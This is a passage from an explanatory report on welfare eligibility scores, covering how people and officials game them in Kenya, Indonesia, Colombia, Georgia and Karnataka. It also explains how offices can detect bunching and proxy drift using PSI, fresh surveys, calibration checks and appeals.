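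| Rule | Weight | Intercept | Score of the person with cost 2 | Score of the person with cost 0.5 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 12 | 2.13 |
| Standard, intercept corrected | 1 | −1.25 | 9.25 | 10.75 | 0.56 |
| Robust | 0.67 | 2.78 | 9.67 | 10.33 | 0.22 |

Correcting the intercept removes most of the error, and the smaller weight then removes more than half of the rest. If nobody gamed the score, the robust rule's error would be 0.42 and the standard rule's would be zero.

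The best weight for a signal also depends on who can game it most easily. If they are the people the programme wants to reach, gaming it is a sign that they qualify, and the robust rule tends to give the signal more weight.

Björkegren and colleagues also ran a simulation with three signals and settings chosen to make gaming matter a lot. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once the simulated people responded. Retraining on the gamed data did not help for long, because the weight on the most easily gamed signal kept switching between heavy and light. After about a thousand rounds, the error was still over 1,000. The robust rule had an error of 7.3 on the training data and 6.9 in use.

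### The experiment in Kenya

Simulated people follow the model exactly, so the researchers tested the method on 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app, Smart Sensing, which recorded data such as when they called and texted, which apps they used, their battery level and their location, but not the content of messages. The app turned this data into more than 1,000 features. Smart Sensing imitated the lending apps through which 27% of Kenyan adults then had a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to its predictions about them.

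Each week participants received a base payment, typically 100 shillings (about a dollar), for uploading their data. In most weeks they could also earn a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. In some weeks they were asked to do nothing more, for comparison. People's responses to the extra payments showed how much it cost them to change each behaviour.

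| Behaviour | Estimated cost (cents per action squared) | Extra actions a week if each earns one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the contacts list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who texts you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The last column is the reciprocal of the first figure, as the formula *β* / *c* requires. Texts were easy to change, calls were much harder, and getting more people to text was hardest. Complicated measures, such as day-to-day variation in a person's number of texts, were harder to change than simple counts. The costs are comparable only between behaviours counted in the same unit, and some are rough estimates. A direct estimate of the response for texts sent, 25 per cent of reward, has a standard error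 of 16.

People who called their technical skills advanced found gaming 9% easier on average. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th, so the more able person would gain more from the same rule in a real lending app.

In the last eight weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high-income earners. Other targets included marital status and intelligence, measured by a puzzle test. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule, trained with a common method called LASSO, or a robust one, each using at most three signals. They also randomised whether participants saw only the target or also saw the weights and a calculator that showed what each behaviour would earn.

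For income, the standard rule rewarded calls made and texts received and penalised texts sent. The robust rule kept almost the same weight on calls, cut the penalty on texts sent by about three-quarters, dropped texts received and added a penalty on evening texts.

People could not easily guess the rules. When the weights were secret, 39% of the average changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when participants could see the weights.

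The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each person's payment under the rule with the payment they should have received, given their true characteristic. The table reports the root mean squared error in dollars, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large mistakes.

| | Income, standard | Income, robust | All targets, standard | All targets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour from unrewarded weeks | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
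| In use, weights secret | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, weights disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Across all targets, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error 9% higher than the secret standard rule's. When the weights were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.02). When the weights were secret, the robust rule's error was 2% lower, which could easily be chance.

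The difference for income alone is not statistically significant. Under the income rule, a participant needed about 160 more calls to earn a dollar, so there was little gaming for the robust rule to prevent.

### How far the Kenyan result extends

The phone data predicted the true characteristics badly, explaining under 3% of the variation in income and intelligence. Björkegren and colleagues attribute this to a small, fairly uniform group observed for a short time. Paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error for those targets by only about 1%. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure harms an ordinary score and that the robust method limits the harm. It is weaker evidence about a score accurate enough to lend on, which would have more accuracy to lose.

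The choice of targets probably favoured the method. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix that they preferred targets for which the standard and robust rules differed enough, a criterion missing from their published plan. They acknowledge that such targets may be more sensitive to gaming than randomly selected ones. They also lost a week of data to a server failure and dropped one target, age, because of a coding error. Adding back the weeks they had left out did not change the main result.

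The model predicted the ranking of the rules more reliably than the size of their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Each challenge lasted only a week, so the experiment didn't test what happens when borrowers have months to learn a rule and teach it to their friends.

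Nobody knows yet whether the gain extends beyond linear rules. The general approach can in principle use any kind of model, but the experiment tested only linear rules with up to three signals. The poverty score in Bangladesh used 1,578 features in many small decision trees, where the effect of an extra call on the score depends on the person's other behavior. A scorer would need to know the cost of changing each feature, and the Kenyan team published costs for 64 out of more than 1,000. People may also find such a model too complicated to game even when they know how it works.

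A government that can't run an experiment could ask people to predict responses instead. The Kenyan team asked 158 online workers and 13 specialists to guess how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for a given reward. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs of changing behaviour was only 0.30. Even so, in simulations of a disclosed income rule, the guesses reduced the error from $3.88 under the standard rule to $3.64 under a robust rule built on guessed costs. A robust rule built on measured costs had an error of $3.59. For a rule predicting intelligence, the guessed costs made no real difference.

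Dropping every signal that people can easily change is simpler, but it discards information. Average battery level, for example, was among the most predictive signals in the Kenyan data but was easy to manipulate. In the researchers' simulations, scores that dropped such signals did worse than scores that kept them with smaller weights.

Some costs have a market price. If a second meter costs 120 to install and the benefit is worth 50 a month, a family recovers the cost in under three months, and the scorer should expect families to buy one.

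### False reports and real purchases in Indonesia

The harm from a welfare score depends heavily on whether people only hide their possessions or stop buying them. England and Scotland once taxed houses by the number of windows, and owners boarded windows up. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested whether a modern proxy means test has a similar effect.

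In 2015 the Indonesian government interviewed 25 million households to decide who should get aid. Researchers randomised two of the questions across the country's 34 provinces. Depending on the province, households had to say either whether they owned a flat-screen television or how many rooms they had. They also had to say either how many active SIM cards they had or whether they had a modern toilet. The government did not use the added questions in its formula, but households couldn't know that.

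About six months later, households in the provinces with the television question were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television in a separate national survey, but television sales there did not fall. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from underreporting rather than fewer purchases. The difference had disappeared a year later. The number of SIM cards did not change detectably, though that estimate is less precise.

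This is only somewhat reassuring about real behaviour, because households faced one new question among many and the government kept its formula secret. A family that knew it would lose the benefit by owning a television might have gone without one. A published electricity limit makes it much clearer to people what they need to stay under.

The false reports themselves are more worrying for someone building a score. People gave them in a survey that had no link to the aid programme. A scorer would normally use this kind of survey as the reference measure, and testing a score against it would not reveal the mistake.

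### The bunching test

When a benefit ends at a fixed limit, strategic responses often leave unusually many people just on the qualifying side. Economists call this bunching, and they detect it by comparing the number of people just below the limit with the number just above. In most populations these numbers should otherwise be similar, because nothing else changes abruptly between, for example, 200 and 201 kWh.

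The model predicts which families will cut their electricity use to qualify for the benefit. In an invented example, the benefit is worth 50, and cutting *d* kWh costs a family ½ × 0.1 × *d*². Cutting 10 kWh then costs 5, and cutting 30 costs 45. A family will cut up to about 32 kWh, the square root of 2 × 50 / 0.1. Before launch, the office can use its billing data to count the homes that use between 201 and about 230 kWh. After launch, it can check whether fewer homes fall in that range.

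| Monthly kWh | Homes before the limit | Homes after the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 171–180 | 420 | 415 |
| 181–190 | 400 | 430 |
| 191–200 | 380 | 600 |
| 201–210 | 360 | 180 |
| 211–220 | 340 | 280 |
| 221–230 | 320 | 315 |

A count of 360 typically varies by about 19 through chance, so chance can't explain a drop to 180. About 245 homes have moved below the limit, roughly a quarter of the 1,020 that had a reason to, according to the model.

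One reason so few respond is that most people can't see how much power they have used. *Quantity misperception in household electricity consumption*, a trial registration, describes a subsidy that makes electricity free for homes averaging less than 10 kWh a day, while other homes pay for every unit. Its billing data show homes spread over a wide range below the limit and many others just above it. An auditor who looks only at the last few units below a limit would therefore undercount the response.

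The test is much stronger when it includes a comparison without the limit. In Bhutan, Dendup and Toyama (2023) found that homes bunched at 100 kWh a month after the government made that amount free in rural areas. Families on American military bases paid for electricity above a monthly allocation and received a rebate for using less, until all their electricity became free in 2019. Grant and Brolinson (2022), in *Bunching in Residential Electricity Consumption*, use this change to compare the same kind of household with and without a price.

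The test can't show how people got below the limit. A household recorded at 195 kWh may have switched off a fan, added a meter, bribed a meter reader or used 195 kWh all along. The test also misses anyone whose record moves far past the limit.

### How officials changed scores in Colombia

Colombia's poverty score ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and city families needed a score of 47 or less to get subsidised health insurance. Municipalities interviewed households and processed the answers themselves. Camacho and Conover studied about 18 million people in the urban records for 1994 to 2003.

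Before 1998, the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. Many people thought that an interview was enough to get the benefit, so local politicians could gain from holding more of them. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula. From 1998, a jump appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at 47, and it grew until 2003.

Camacho and Conover then tested explanations other than cheating. An economic downturn could have made more people poor, but national surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed a smooth distribution. Officials could have got better at finding poor districts, but the balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods hardly changed. The researchers also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the original scores, and the recalculated scores showed the same jump,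 so most of the cheating was in the answers, not the final number.

One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but they all had a score of 31, identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk. A search for repeated answers found these records, which a bunching test would have missed because 31 is nowhere near the threshold.

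That search flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey. The count depends on how similar records had to be for the researchers to call them suspicious, so it doesn't measure the number of false records. The jump at 47 was larger in places with closer mayoral races. It also seemed smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, which fits the idea that officials cheated less when others were watching.

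### How households lowered their scores in Georgia

In Georgia, a country in the Caucasus, families lowered their own poverty scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied a cash benefit that shrinks in steps as a family's score rises, with an especially large drop at a score of 65,000. Families' first scores were spread smoothly across that point, but their final scores bunched just below it.

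Families could ask for a new assessment after a year. About 10% of those scoring just below 65,000 asked for one, compared with about 30% of those just above. There was no such jump in reassessments started by the agency, or at the smaller steps in the benefit. This suggests that people have less reason to game the score when a benefit falls gradually than when it stops abruptly.

Families that had asked for a new assessment were much less likely to report livestock and other farm assets when they were reassessed. Their land and housing did not change. The records can't show whether they had sold the animals or hidden them, a difference that matters a great deal to the family. The extra benefits added 25% to what the state had originally spent on households near the cut-off.

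The families who responded to the cut-off tended to be rural and somewhat poorer than others near it. Giving livestock less weight would make the score harder to game, but it could take money from some of the neediest families in the group. In the model, this is the case where gaming is partly a sign of need.

### Karnataka's 200 free units

The Indian state of Karnataka has given homes free electricity since July 2023 under the Gruha Jyothi scheme. Each home gets a free allowance based on its past use and pays for any units above it, but a home that uses more than 200 units in a month pays for all of them. The Hindu's *Over 15.9 lakh consumers benefiting from Gruha Jyothi scheme in MESCOM jurisdiction* gives the example of a home with an allowance of 120 units, which pays for 10 units if it uses 130 and for all 210 if it uses 210. At an assumed price of 6 rupees a unit, this home would pay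 480 rupees for using 200 units and 1,206 rupees for using 201.

Neighbouring Tamil Nadu has a smaller cliff. According to CAG, a consumer group in Chennai, a home that uses more than 500 units in two months gets 100 free units instead of 200.

Karnataka based each home's free electricity allowance on its average use between April 2022 and March 2023, before the scheme began, which makes the allowance hard to game. The state first added 10% to this average, then in 2024 replaced the 10% with 10 units, according to CSIS's *Karnataka modifies the rules governing the “Gruha Jyothi” scheme* (2024). The change helps homes that used under 100 units and hurts those that used more. A home that used to consume 53 units can now use 63 for free. Many homes may therefore increase their use up to the allowance, and a welfare office that later reads their meters will partly be measuring the subsidy's effect.

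The 200-unit cutoff affects fewer people than the allowance does. The energy minister put average use at about 53 units a month per meter, according to The Hindu's *Gruha Jyothi guidelines for new houses*. WebJosh carries a 2024 report that only about 200,000 of more than 20 million domestic customers averaged over 200 units. A home that averages 170 can still exceed the cutoff in a hot month.

Officials worry more about people rearranging their meters. In June 2026 the chief minister complained that some people had five or six meters in their name and that some homes used their free power for business, according to IANS's *Karnataka govt collecting beneficiary data to check misuse of guarantee schemes* (2026). But an ordinary landlord also has several meters in one name. The scheme allows one connection per beneficiary and includes tenants whose meter is in the landlord's name, according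 to *All About Karnataka's Gruha Jyothi Scheme*. Officials can tell a landlord from a family that has split its supply only by checking other records.

| | Landlord with five flats | Family that split its supply |
|---|---|---|
| Meters in one name | 5 | 2 |
| Date of connection | Years before the scheme | Second meter added after launch |
| Monthly units | 0, 48, 61, 75, 110 | 175, 180 |
| Use on the old meter when a new one arrived | Unchanged | Fell from 355 to 180 |
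| Kitchens | 5 | 1 |

A sudden fall in use on the old meter, with total use unchanged, is the best sign in the billing data. Even then, someone should visit, because a family that rents out half its house produces the same pattern.

Bunching can also have innocent causes. A block of identical one-room flats may have similar readings that fall just below a limit. Meter readers may round to 200. An older price band that starts at the same number will have led people to stay below it before the scheme began, so the comparison with earlier data matters. Odd changes over time need care too. The Hindu's *Free 200 units power* quotes customers who asked how the state would work out the average for a home they had moved into six months earlier, or for a flat that had stood empty until new tenants came.

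Karnataka began checking beneficiaries of its Gruha Jyothi free electricity scheme at home on 1 July 2026. IANS's *K'taka to begin Gruha Jyothi free electricity beneficiary verification drive* (2026) lists the documents they had to show, including a rental agreement for tenants. Tenants without a written agreement are the most likely to be mistaken for a landlord's attempt to cheat the scheme. Nagaraja's *ಗೃಹ ಜ್ಯೋತಿ ಪರಿಶೀಲನೆ* (2026) reports that many tenants feared losing their free power and that the Bengaluru electricity company told them not to worry.

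*CESC Skip Door-to-door Audit of Gruha Jyothi Beneficiaries in Mysuru* (Girish, 2026) reports that the local company skipped the home visits and that a source called the exercise futile. By early August, more than 7.3 million of the 16 million beneficiaries had not been surveyed and could lose the benefit (Manjula, 2026, *ಗೃಹಜ್ಯೋತಿ ಫಲಾನುಭವಿಗಳಿಗೆ ಬಿಗ್ ಅಲರ್ಟ್*). If the state stops paying everyone it failed to visit, it will remove honest tenants along with people who split their meters, so the number removed won't measure how common cheating was.

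## Detecting proxy drift

Proxy drift is a change over time in how a signal relates to the hidden attribute it stands for. Free electricity in Karnataka, for example, will probably change what a meter reading there means, because a home can now use more power without being richer. Gaming can cause drift, but so can new appliances, new prices and recessions. The system keeps producing scores when drift occurs, so the scorer has to check for it deliberately.

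### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example from electricity records | Does the old score still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift | The grid reaches 10,000 poor village homes that use little power | Yes, because a low reading still means what it did |
| Proxy drift | Well-off homes install solar panels and draw less from the grid | No, because some low readings now come from well-off homes |
| Changed hidden attribute | The office stops looking for the long-term poor and starts looking for families that lost a wage last month | No, because it answers the old question |
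| Decayed record links | A family moves out, and the new tenants' use still counts as theirs | No, because it scores the wrong people |

An input shift, a change over time in the distribution of a signal, can show that a score works. If a recession makes families poorer and so they use less electricity, meter readings fall and more families correctly qualify for aid.

Whether a shift does harm also depends on the decision rule. *Temporal Portability of Numeric User Metadata on Twitter* (2026) compared records of the same users at different times. The distribution of account ages changed clearly from quarter to quarter, but the users stayed in nearly the same order. A threshold carried over from an earlier quarter selected a very different share of users. After the researchers reset it to select the original share, it picked mostly the same people. Household electricity use could behave the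 same way. Suppose a hot month raises every home's use by 15%. An office that pays the 20,000 homes with the lowest readings will choose the same homes as before, but one with a 200 kWh limit will turn away a home that went from 180 to 207.

The hidden attribute that a proxy stands in for can change when officials redefine it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that replacing the international poverty line of $2.15 a day with the newer line of $3.00 raises the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty by 64%. The two lines use different base years for prices, but the increase is not just a price adjustment. When a government adopts a higher line, meter readings stay the same, but a threshold fitted to the old line leaves out people who are now officially poor.

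If 8% of families move each year and nobody updates the accounts, about a third of the links between accounts and families will be wrong after five years. A correlation of 0.5 between electricity use and spending would then fall to about 0.33 if the new occupants' living standards were unrelated to those of the previous occupants. The real fall would probably be smaller, since similar families tend to follow one another in the same flat. Refitting the formula would not correct the outdated links.

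### The population stability index

Lenders often monitor input shift with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts the people scored at launch into bins, usually of equal size, and later counts how many people fall between the same limits:

PSI = Σ (share now − share at launch) × ln(share now ÷ share at launch)

| Electricity use, by the limits set at launch | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution |
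|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Highest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By a common rule of thumb in credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 is worth investigating, and a higher value means a large shift. By this rule, 0.135 is worth investigating.

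The rule of thumb doesn't account for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (bins − 1) × (1/n at launch + 1/n now). With five bins and 50 homes each time, that is 0.16, more than in the example. With 10,000 homes each time, it is 0.0008, so even a PSI of 0.02 would reflect a real change, though perhaps a trivial one.

The index also doesn't show the direction of a shift or its cause. If the last column of shares were reversed, so that 10% of homes were in the lowest bin and 30% in the highest, the PSI would still be 0.135. The shift in the table could come from a recession, the arrival of the grid in poor villages, more efficient refrigerators or solar panels. In the first two cases the alarm is false, in the sense that refitting the formula would give roughly the same weights. The office may still have a budget problem, because a fixed limit at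 the top of the lowest bin now admits 30,000 homes out of 100,000 instead of 20,000.

### Drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

A PSI of zero can be just as misleading, because a proxy can stay the same while what it stands for changes. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* describes models that estimate a country's poverty rate between full surveys, using housing quality, possessions, education and household size. These barely change when a family loses its income, so the models predict no rise in poverty when a crisis hits.

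| | Poverty before | Poverty after | Estimate from slow-moving items | Estimate with fast-moving items added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2019/20 lockdowns | 18.5% | 21.9% | A fall | 21.2% |
| Afghanistan, 2011/12 to 2016/17 | 38.3% | 54.5% | 34% to 43% | 53.3% |

The fast-moving items were questions such as whether the household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week. Linear regression, two kinds of decision-tree model and deep learning all failed without them, so a more sophisticated model would not have helped. During Rwanda's growth between 2005/6 and 2010/11, the slow-moving items rose along with living standards, and every model did well.

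These three illustrative cases concern national rates, which are easier to estimate than one family's spending. Fast-moving items also make poor inputs to a score, because nobody can check whether an applicant ate meat last week. They are more useful in a separate survey that doesn't affect anyone's benefit, where the office can use them to detect that the score is out of date.

### Rooftop solar in Andhra Pradesh

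Solar panels change a home's electricity meter reading even when the family lives as before. By 15 November 2026, 739,260 homes in Andhra Pradesh had rooftop systems under a national scheme, according to *AP Ranks Fourth In PM-Surya Ghar Scheme* (Ilyas, 2026). That is about 4% of the state's households.

Andhra Pradesh has excluded families from welfare for using more than 200 or 300 units (kWh) of electricity a month. Suppose a well-off family there uses 360 kWh a month and installs a two-kilowatt solar system. Under net metering, the utility bills the family for the power it takes from the grid minus the power it sends back.

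| Monthly kWh | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the panels | 0 | 240 |
| Used at home as the panels generate it | 0 | 100 |
| Sent to the grid | 0 | 140 |
| Taken from the grid | 360 | 260 |
| Net units billed | 360 | 120 |
| Total use by the family | 360 | 360 |

Under a 300-unit limit, the family is ineligible if the test counts its total use, but eligible if it counts either grid power or net units billed. A neighbour without solar panels who uses 310 units is turned away under all three measures. If the rule specifies only "300 units", whoever connects the billing data to the welfare system chooses the measure.

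Checking the distribution of readings would probably not catch this. Even if all of the state's solar homes had dropped from higher bins into the lowest fifth, the PSI would be about 0.01. The PSI can also stay low where panels are much more common. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 homes, 2,000 use more than 300 kWh, and 1,900 of those are not poor. If 800 of the 1,900 install panels and fall below the limit, the share of homes above it drops from 20% to 12%. With one bin on each side of the limit, the PSI is about 0.05, which counts as stable under the rule of thumb. But the 300 kWh limit now screens out only 1,100 homes that are not poor, down from 1,900.

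Correcting the score by adding points for solar panels as a sign of wealth would be a mistake in Andhra Pradesh. Ilyas reports that 509,004 of the installations, 68.9%, came through a model in which the utility organises the work, aimed mainly at Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that Indian law recognises as historically disadvantaged. If one of these families uses 90 kWh and its panels generate 120 kWh, its net reading is negative, and software that discards negative readings as faulty would drop the family altogether.

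A better repair is to calculate total use, which is the power taken from the grid plus the power generated minus the power sent back. That needs a reading from the panels as well as from the grid meter. Without a panel reading, the office can use the home's electricity use from the 12 months before installation, at least for a few years, or leave electricity out of the score for solar homes and rely on other information.

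Electric cars and heat pumps raise electricity readings. A car driven 1,000 km a month needs roughly 180 kWh, and a heat pump that replaces a gas boiler might add 300 kWh in a cold month. Where only the well-off own electric cars, home charging makes the reading a better sign of wealth until drivers of second-hand electric cars and electric rickshaws start charging at home too. A heat pump installed by a social landlord makes a poor tenant look better off from one month to the next.

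### Interviewing a fresh sample

To find out whether a signal has kept its meaning, the office has to measure the hidden attribute again. It interviews a new random sample, compares the scores with the answers, and checks whether the correlation has fallen. The number of interviews depends on how small a fall it wants to detect:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ (z₁ − z₂))² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

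Here r is a correlation, and z₁ and z₂ are the transformed old and new correlations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, the chance of detecting a fall of that size if it has happened. Suppose a phone score's correlation with household assets fell from 0.59, the figure Aiken and colleagues found in Togo, to the 0.44 they found in Côte d'Ivoire. The z values are 0.678 and 0.472, so the office needs about 190 interviews.

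This calculation treats the 0.59 as exact. If it came from a test on 500 people, the office needs about 300 interviews. If the old and new samples are to be the same size, it needs about 375 in each. Smaller falls take many more interviews to detect. Detecting a fall from 0.59 to 0.54 takes about 1,450, even if the 0.59 is treated as exact.

The new sample must cover the same population as the old one. Phone scores perform worse among villagers than across a whole nation, so an office that tested its score nationally at launch and then re-surveyed only villages would measure a large fall in performance even if the score had not drifted.

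Interviewing a household about everything it consumes cost from $49 in Kyrgyzstan in 2003 to $298 in Yemen in 2014, judging by the survey costs that Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock collected for their work on ageing scores. At those prices, 190 interviews would cost between $9,000 and $57,000, though a small survey usually costs more per interview than a large one.

A single correlation can hide a serious error in a small group, so the office should also check calibration, meaning whether average scores match average survey results in each group. In an invented example, 10% of homes have solar panels, and the office deliberately makes them a larger share of its interviews.

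| | Share of homes | Interviewed | Average score | Average spending by survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panels | 90% | 200 | 112 | 110 | −2 |
| Panels | 10% | 100 | 88 | 121 | 33 |
| All, weighted by share | 100% | 300 | 109.6 | 111.1 | 1.5 |

The score looks almost perfect overall, but homes with solar panels spend 33 more per person than it predicts. If spending typically differs from the score by 40, the average for 100 homes is uncertain by only about 4, so chance can't explain the gap. Checking each additional group takes perhaps 100 more interviews, and the check misses errors in groups that nobody thought to examine separately.

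### Random checks and appeals

A score meant to detect wrongdoing needs a different test, because people rarely admit to wrongdoing in a survey. An office can repeat its random checks of unflagged people each year and compare the results. The benefit office that flagged single claimants with low water use found five living elsewhere in its random check of 400 unflagged claimants. If a year later it again finds 180 among the flagged, but 16 in the repeated random check, the estimated number missed has risen from 117 to 373, and the share the score catches has fallen from about 61% to 33%. Perhaps claimants who live elsewhere have learned to leave a tap running to avoid being flagged.

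The hit rate would be the same in both years, so the office would have noticed nothing without the random checks. These checks require 400 short reviews a year and, as in the cannabis example, are of little use when the behaviour is very rare.

Tracking appeals takes little extra work, since the office has to handle them anyway, and they arrive within weeks. Suppose the office refuses 2,000 families a month, of whom 60 appeal and 12 win. If 180 appeal a few months later and 81 win, the share of successful appeals has risen from 20% to 45%, and something has probably gone wrong. The files may show that most of the families who won had estimated meter readings from the same depot.

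The share of appeals that succeed is more useful to the office than the number of appeals, which can rise just because a charity has started helping people fill in the form. Appeals cannot reveal inclusion errors, because nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received. They also miss people who never learn why they were refused, as happened to families in Telangana.

### How fast a proxy means test ages

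The best evidence on the speed of drift comes from proxy means tests. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) used national surveys from four African countries over ten years. Inclusion and exclusion errors averaged 42.4% with current data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update to the test. Governments typically update only every five to eight years, by which time errors would be 19% to 32% higher than at the start.

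A longer draft from the same year covers 25 survey rounds between 2008 and 2019 in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. Aiken and colleagues kept only households that had answered every round, from 424 in Tanzania to 3,393 in Ghana. As in the Bangladeshi study, they tested each model on randomly chosen households held out of training. To simulate an outdated score, they took a model from one round, applied it to a household's characteristics from the same or a different round, and compared the result with the household's later consumption. They could therefore vary the age of the model and the age of the household data separately.

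For a programme that pays the poorest 30%, where errors start at 37%, their estimates give

extra errors in percentage points = 1.85 × d + 0.65 × m − 0.15 × d × m

where d is the age of the household data in years and m the age of the model. Old household data therefore do about three times as much harm per year as an old model. The formula has a surprising consequence after five years.

| Household data | Model | Extra errors |
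|---|---|---|
| New | New | 0 |
| New | Five years old | 3.3 points |
| Five years old | New | 9.3 points |
| Five years old | Five years old | 8.8 points |

Refitting the model without updating five-year-old household data gains nothing. The half-point difference between the last two rows is too small to trust, but the general lesson seems sound, since a new model is meant to be used with current data. A government that can afford only one update should collect the household data again.

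Household data go out of date quickly because families change. Research in Rwanda cited in the draft found that at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 99.9% of households within four years. Errors grew by 0.8 points a year in Tanzania and 3.9 in Uganda, so a country that relies on the average growth rate could badly misjudge its own. More complex models were slightly more accurate at the start but did not lose accuracy more slowly.

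Estimates of the speed vary in other studies. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle found that errors rose by 7 to 9 points within a year or two, but they tested the fresh score on the same households they had used to fit it, which understates the starting error. Research in Burkina Faso found a rise of about 2 points a year, close to the average in *Moving targets*. An earlier paper from that project, *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020), found that a proxy means test was 14% more accurate than selection by the community when judged by poverty at the time, but less accurate when judged by later poverty.

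The six-country estimate may be too low for real registers. Families that split up or moved away were the least likely to answer every round, and their circumstances probably changed the most.

Aiken and colleagues also weighed the cost of updating against the benefits that go to the wrong families. Adjusted for price differences between countries, visiting every household on the register costs about $13 each, while a sample survey to refit the model costs about $3 per registered household. They concluded that most programmes should do both every one to three years, though the best interval depends on how much money is at stake. A programme in Togo with a budget of $69 per registered household should update every six years, one in Ghana with $106 every four, and one in Ecuador with $1,060 every year. Giving more weight to money that reaches poorer families made the recommended updates slightly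 more frequent.

### Whether phone scores last longer

A phone score may still lose accuracy over time, even though phone records arrive every day. The *Moving targets* draft suggests that a phone score could be preferable to a proxy means test that is six or more years out of date. In the Togolese simulation, the phone score's exclusion error was 13 points higher, a gap that would take nearly eight years to close at 1.7 points a year. Both figures depend on the phone score not losing accuracy too.

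There is little evidence on proxy drift. In *Time Is (Not) Money*, Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024) studied 505 people in Haiti who were surveyed in person in 2018 and again by phone in April 2021. The predictions of a model trained on the 2018 data had a correlation of 0.44 with household assets that year. When the same model used recent phone records, the correlation with assets in 2021 was 0.37.

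Retraining on the 2021 data did not solve the problem, as the new model reached only 0.32. According to the paper's abstract, the old model was 15% to 30% less accurate than a new one, but the results table shows the old model doing better. The 15% to 30% figure is consistent with the old model's decline between the two dates. The 2021 phone records may have contained less information about wealth, or the phone survey may have measured wealth less well than the visits had.

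All of these differences could also be due to chance. By the sample-size formula, detecting a fall from 0.44 to 0.37 with 80% power would take about 2,100 people in each round.

Two of the paper's details show how a phone signal can drift. The average top-up rose by 27% among people who were in the poorest third in 2018, but by only 4% among those in the richest third, so top-ups separated the two groups less well than before. Some of that narrowing must come from families that moved up or down the ranking in between. People were also switching to apps such as WhatsApp. The operator can see how much data an app uses but not whom the person called, so a model that counts contacts misses those of someone who stops using ordinary calls.

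Links between people and their phone records also broke quickly. The researchers had matched 1,129 people to their 2018 phone records but could interview and match only 505 of them in 2021. Many of the others' lines had been dead for more than six months. Wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to remain in the sample, so an office that re-surveys people through their old numbers will lose touch with the poorest first.

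The World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, which reports on the four-country study, calls for more work to establish whether phone data can track changes in people's lives. Until that is established, a government should assume a phone score needs new interviews about as often as a proxy means test.

### A monitoring schedule

The intervals below suit a welfare programme of moderate size. The yearly survey should fall in the same season each time.

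| When | What to check | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Zero, missing and estimated readings; PSI by region; share of appeals that succeed | PSI above 0.1 in any region, or the share of successful appeals doubles |
| Every quarter | A random sample of record links, checked at the door; bunching just below any limit | More wrong links than at launch, or a new pile-up below a limit |
| Every year | A fresh survey of 400 to 1,000 households, with calibration by group; random checks of unflagged people | A fall in correlation, or a gap in any group, that chance can't explain |
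| Every one to three years | Household data for everyone, then the model | In every case |
| At once | A new tariff, subsidy, solar scheme or poverty line, or an economic crisis | Survey the people affected before making more decisions about them |

When the yearly survey shows a fall, the office can score the interviewed families in several ways to look for the cause. The figures here are invented.

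| How the office scores the interviewed families | Correlation with spending |
|---|---|
| At launch | 0.56 |
| Now, as the system does it | 0.40 |
| After correcting wrong record links | 0.45 |
| Also with household data from the new interviews | 0.53 |
| Also with a refitted model | 0.54 |

Wrong links account for 0.05 of the fall, old household data for 0.08 and the old model for 0.01. This office should repair its links and revisit households, but does not need to update the model for now. Updating the model would probably matter much more where solar panels had spread widely.

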